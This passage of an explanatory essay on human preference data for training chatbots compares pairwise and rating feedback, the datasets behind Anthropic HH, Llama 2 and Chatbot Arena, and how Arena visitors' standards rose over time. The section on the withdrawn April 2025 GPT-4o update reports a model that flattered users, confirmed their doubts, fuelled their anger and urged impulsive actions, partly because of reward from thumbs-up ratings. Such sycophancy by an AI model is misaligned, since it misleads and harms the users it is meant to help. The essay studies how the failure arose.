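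The choice of test also affects which form looks better. RewardBench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval all rely on comparisons between two responses, so they may favour models trained on comparisons. In Wang and colleagues' DPO runs, models trained on comparisons beat those trained on converted ratings by 5.1 points on Arena-Hard and 7.8 on AlpacaEval, but by only 0.05 on MT-Bench, where the judge scores each response on its own. Bansal, Dang and Grover had similarly found that a reward model trained on comparisons had a clear advantage only when people evaluated responses by comparing them. However, Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench to choose which version of each chatbot to keep, which may have narrowed the gap on that test.

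Pairwise tests are a particularly poor match for feedback about strength of preference, because an ordinary win rate counts every win equally, however large the improvement. CDPO and DPO performed almost equally on held-out pairs when every pair had the same weight. CDPO did better only when the pairs were weighted by the amounts raters had given or by another language model's assessment of what was important, so the weighted test relied on the same kind of judgement as the training.

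## Evidence from deployed systems and published datasets

In a training experiment, researchers decide who judges which responses. The developer of a public chatbot has less control, because users write the prompts and choose whether to judge the responses. Records from these chatbots, and the datasets developers publish, show which forms of preference are in use and how they can fail.

### The forms that developers collect

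Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that nearly everyone trains on comparisons stored as a winner and a loser, and stores any ratings separately. The questions people answered to produce this data vary much more. Anthropic's HH ("helpful" and "harmless") dataset comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), and *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's comparisons. The table compares these with other datasets and two public products.

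| Source | Question | Possible answers | Does an answer show that both responses are bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH (2022) | Which response is more helpful and honest? In a separate set, which is more harmful? | Eight degrees, no tie | No |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Which response is better, and by how much? | Degrees from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure" | No |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | How good is this response, and why? (A language model answers.) | A score and a written critique | Yes |
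| Chatbot Arena (since 2023) | Which response is better? | A, B, tie or "both are bad" | Yes |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | How good is this response on each of five qualities? | Five grades per quality | Yes |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | Which response is better, and by how much? | Six degrees, no tie; raters may reject both | Only if the rater rejects both |
| MultiPref (2024) | Which response is better, and by how much? | A winner with a strength, or a tie | No |
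| CardinalPrefs (2025) | Which response is better, and what would you pay to get it? | A winner and an amount of money | No |
| ChatGPT's thumbs | None; users click if they wish | Up, down or no click | For one response only |

Lambert considers NVIDIA's HelpSteer series the best example of open human preference data with a documented collection process. Few open models have anything comparable.

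Filtering and workers' habits shaped the data, as did the wording of the question. Before reducing the eight degrees to a winner and a loser, Bai and colleagues left out every comparison in which the worker chose the weakest degree of preference, so HH contains no pairs that a worker found almost equal. For the main set, workers had to judge helpfulness and honesty together, but they seldom checked facts and often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

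For the harmlessness set, workers tried to provoke the chatbot and then picked the more harmful of two responses. Reversing these choices ranks the responses by harmlessness without losing any information about their order. But each conversation continued from the response the worker picked, so the harmlessness conversations tended to get worse as they went on, while the helpfulness conversations got better. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advise other developers to let workers pick the better response.

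Jiang and colleagues describe how another team collected a yes-or-no safety label for each response as well as the comparison, because the winner of a comparison can still be harmful. That team's loss function pushes the scores of safe and unsafe responses to opposite sides of zero, which applies the tutorials' ranking with a dividing line to safety.

Graded comparisons don't record whether either response is good, so changes in the grades are hard to interpret. Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches while it was improving its chatbot. The share of "negligibly better or unsure" answers grew sharply, and the share of strong preferences fell. *Llama 2* attributes this to progress, since raters increasingly had to choose between two good responses. That is plausible, but two equally bad responses would receive the same grade, so the grades alone can't show that the responses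 improved.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

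OpenAI published two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and mentions users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals it uses in training. The second says that the update combined several changes, including changes to memory and data freshness and an additional reward based on those ratings.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. In that assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and "likely" amplified the shift, but that the thumbs are often useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI does not say in either account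 how much weight the thumbs had, how it turned them into a reward, or what the model would have been like without them. The two accounts therefore support only the claim that the thumbs probably contributed.

The thumbs ratings were a plausible source of trouble because they capture so little. Each one records one person's reaction to one response, without a comparison. A writer who gives the kind response B a thumbs up has not seen the blunt response A and can't say whether it would have been more useful. The writer also clicks soon after reading, before trying to fix the story's ending. And the ratings come only from people who chose to give them.

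This self-selection can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose that 10,000 users receive A and another 10,000 receive B. More people are satisfied with A, but those who like B are four times as likely to click, because praise puts them in the mood to return it. All the figures are invented:

| | A, blunt | B, kind |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| Thumbs up | 70 (1% of the satisfied) | 240 (4% of the satisfied) |
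| Thumbs down | 60 (2% of the dissatisfied) | 80 (2% of the dissatisfied) |
| Share of clicks that are up | 54% | 75% |

More data would not help, since a million users with the same habits would produce the same percentages. A developer would need to find out how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to click, for instance by asking a random sample of users for their opinion.

The example also shows how an extra reward can weaken an existing one. Suppose the main reward gives A 0.7 and B 0.5, so that on its own it favours A. If the developer adds the share of clicks that are up, the totals become 1.24 for A and 1.25 for B, and training will push the model slightly towards B, although the main reward has not changed.

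Comparisons might not have prevented the failure. Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users while the rest kept the old model. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results suggested that users liked the update. OpenAI doesn't report the three measures separately, but it mentions no warning from the side-by-side preferences. A user who enjoys flattery may well choose the flattering response in a side-by-side comparison.

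Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent time with the model, warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, for which the company had no test before release. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the good results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy, give long-term satisfaction more weight, and hold back a release over the model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. These remedies change who judges, when they judge and what they look for, but they don't replace thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with comparisons.

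### Four buttons on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's developers chose comparisons because they couldn't expect a large and changing public to share one grading standard (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). Visitors write their own prompts and may continue the conversation before voting, and the site reveals the models' names only after they vote. By 2025 the site had collected over 3 million votes (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*).

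Besides a button for each response, visitors have buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". Chiang and colleagues describe both as options for visitors who are unsure, but they mean different things. A tie compares the two responses with each other, while "both are bad" judges them against the visitor's own standard, which makes it an absolute judgement inside a comparison.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe a simple model of the vote. A visitor presses "both are bad" if even the better response falls below their standard, and otherwise picks the better one. If we treat the standard as a third item to rank, like the artificial label in calibrated label ranking, there are six possible orders without ties. Each vote covers two of them:

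| Vote | Orders it covers |
|---|---|
| A is better | A ≻ B ≻ standard, or A ≻ standard ≻ B |
| B is better | B ≻ A ≻ standard, or B ≻ standard ≻ A |
| Both are bad | standard ≻ A ≻ B, or standard ≻ B ≻ A |

A vote for A doesn't show whether B was good enough. Someone who prefers the general advice D to the mockery C might still vote "both are bad", and the record would then omit that preference. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest always asking both which response is better and whether the responses are acceptable.

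Arena ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. A vote with a winner is coded as 1 or 0. The site shows closely matched models together more often because they are the hardest to rank against each other. To correct for this, it divides each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair. Chiang and colleagues say the approach extends to ties. In the ratings that Chen, Zheng and Zhu compute from Arena's data, "tie" and "both are bad" votes count as half a win for each model. Like pairs stored as "equally preferable", these votes pull the two scores together, so a visitor who rejects both responses slightly raises the weaker model's rating.

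Merging the two votes in this way hardly affects the ranking. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu used only votes with a winner, the new ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with the old ones. But merging the votes hides how satisfied visitors were. If 40 visitors vote for A, 30 for B and 30 for neither, A's average score is 55 per cent whether those 30 liked both responses or couldn't use either.

### Standards that rise over time

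The separate button made it possible to see visitors' standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed the same throughout. They measured how the votes on each pair changed from month to month:

| Vote | Average share | Change per month |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 points |
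| One response wins | 63.9% | −1.62 points |

The stronger model won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner. That share fell during the first months, when there were few votes, but showed no trend in 2024, while the share of "both are bad" votes kept rising. Visitors therefore ranked the models much as before but found them acceptable less often. An analyst who combined ties with "both are bad" votes would have seen their total share rise by 1.62 percentage points a month, and might have concluded that visitors were finding the models harder to tell apart.

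The change isn't due only to different people voting. Among visitors the researchers followed for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. Visitors who arrived later were also harsher in their first vote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu think people judge each chatbot against all the AI they have used, so their standard rises as the field improves. Across the whole site, visitors rejected both responses in 19.4 per cent of votes in May 2023 and 20.6 per cent in August 2024, even though the models had become far better by then.

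The main alternative explanation is that prompts got harder. Adjusting for each prompt's language, subject, difficulty and length lowered the trend only to 1.57 points, but the records don't contain the prompts, so visitors may have asked for more in ways the difficulty labels missed. For prompts that recur often, the estimate was 1.61 points, with too few votes to rule out zero. The researchers also identified visitors by network address, which several people can share. Because the models improved almost steadily over time, the data can't separate the effect of better AI from that of anything else that grew over those months.

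Whatever the cause, an absolute judgement from 2023 may not mean the same as one from 2024. A developer who trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from both years could be mixing two standards, and one who tracked only the approval rate could think an unchanged model had got worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested a correction on 18 frequently judged models. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that drift from the model's results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Developers could also correct for drift by keeping a few old models in use for reference.

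### Reasons behind the votes

A vote also omits the reason for the choice. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, tried to reconstruct the reasons for 18,319 Arena votes. Despite the title, these are comparisons, not thumbs, and the researchers removed ties. They showed GPT-4o each prompt, both responses and the visitor's choice, and asked it for the likely reasons. After grouping similar answers and dropping rare ones, they had 21 categories. These were the most common, and one vote could have several:

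| Likely reason | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 48% |
| Thoroughness | 39% |
| Accuracy | 29% |
| Conciseness | 15% |
| Relevance | 15% |
| Engagement | 11% |

Thoroughness and conciseness conflict, so a single score for "better" has to average over them or reflect when each applies. Humour mattered in questions about the arts but almost never in questions about computing. The researchers also ranked the models separately for each reason. GPT-4 came first overall but third for conciseness, where the older GPT-3.5 came first.

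The 21 categories cover more than 89 per cent of the distinct reasons that GPT-4o listed. The paper's abstract describes this as 89 per cent of the variation across individuals, but the researchers grouped reasons and did not measure how people differ. The researchers asked GPT-4o for "stylistic" reasons, which may have made accuracy look less important than it was.

To check GPT-4o's reasons, Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 50 other people why the visitors might have made their choices. These people selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70 per cent of the time and "other reason(s)" in 8 per cent of cases. This makes the reasons plausible, but the visitors themselves never confirmed them. GPT-4o and a stranger might both think a visitor valued clarity when the visitor picked the response because it agreed with the visitor's views.

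### Changes that come with the form

Comparing these records can't show which form is best, because the people and tasks also differ. Chiang and colleagues count 143 people who contributed to Anthropic's HH data, all in English, and about 90,000 who contributed to Arena's first 243,000 conversations, in 149 languages. Anthropic paid its workers and told them what to look for. Arena's visitors came to compare chatbots, and many asked technical questions. If people preferred different responses in the two datasets, the number of rating options is only one of many possible causes.

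Comparisons over time within a single product have the same problem. While Meta's chatbot was improving, the company also hired more raters and collected longer conversations. OpenAI changed several parts of GPT-4o's training at once. The Arena study comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the models stayed the same and the same visitors gave both kinds of judgement. However, it measured how stable the judgements were and did not train any models on them.

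The GPT-4o case is therefore good evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback can mislead in a deployed system, but it does not show whether another form of feedback would have produced a better model. To test this, a developer could randomly assign users to give thumbs or to compare responses, train one model on each kind of feedback, and ask people weeks later which model had served them better. Outsiders would struggle to run such a trial. Lambert points out that commercial RLHF is closed, so nobody outside a company can check even whether its model reflects the instructions it gave its raters.
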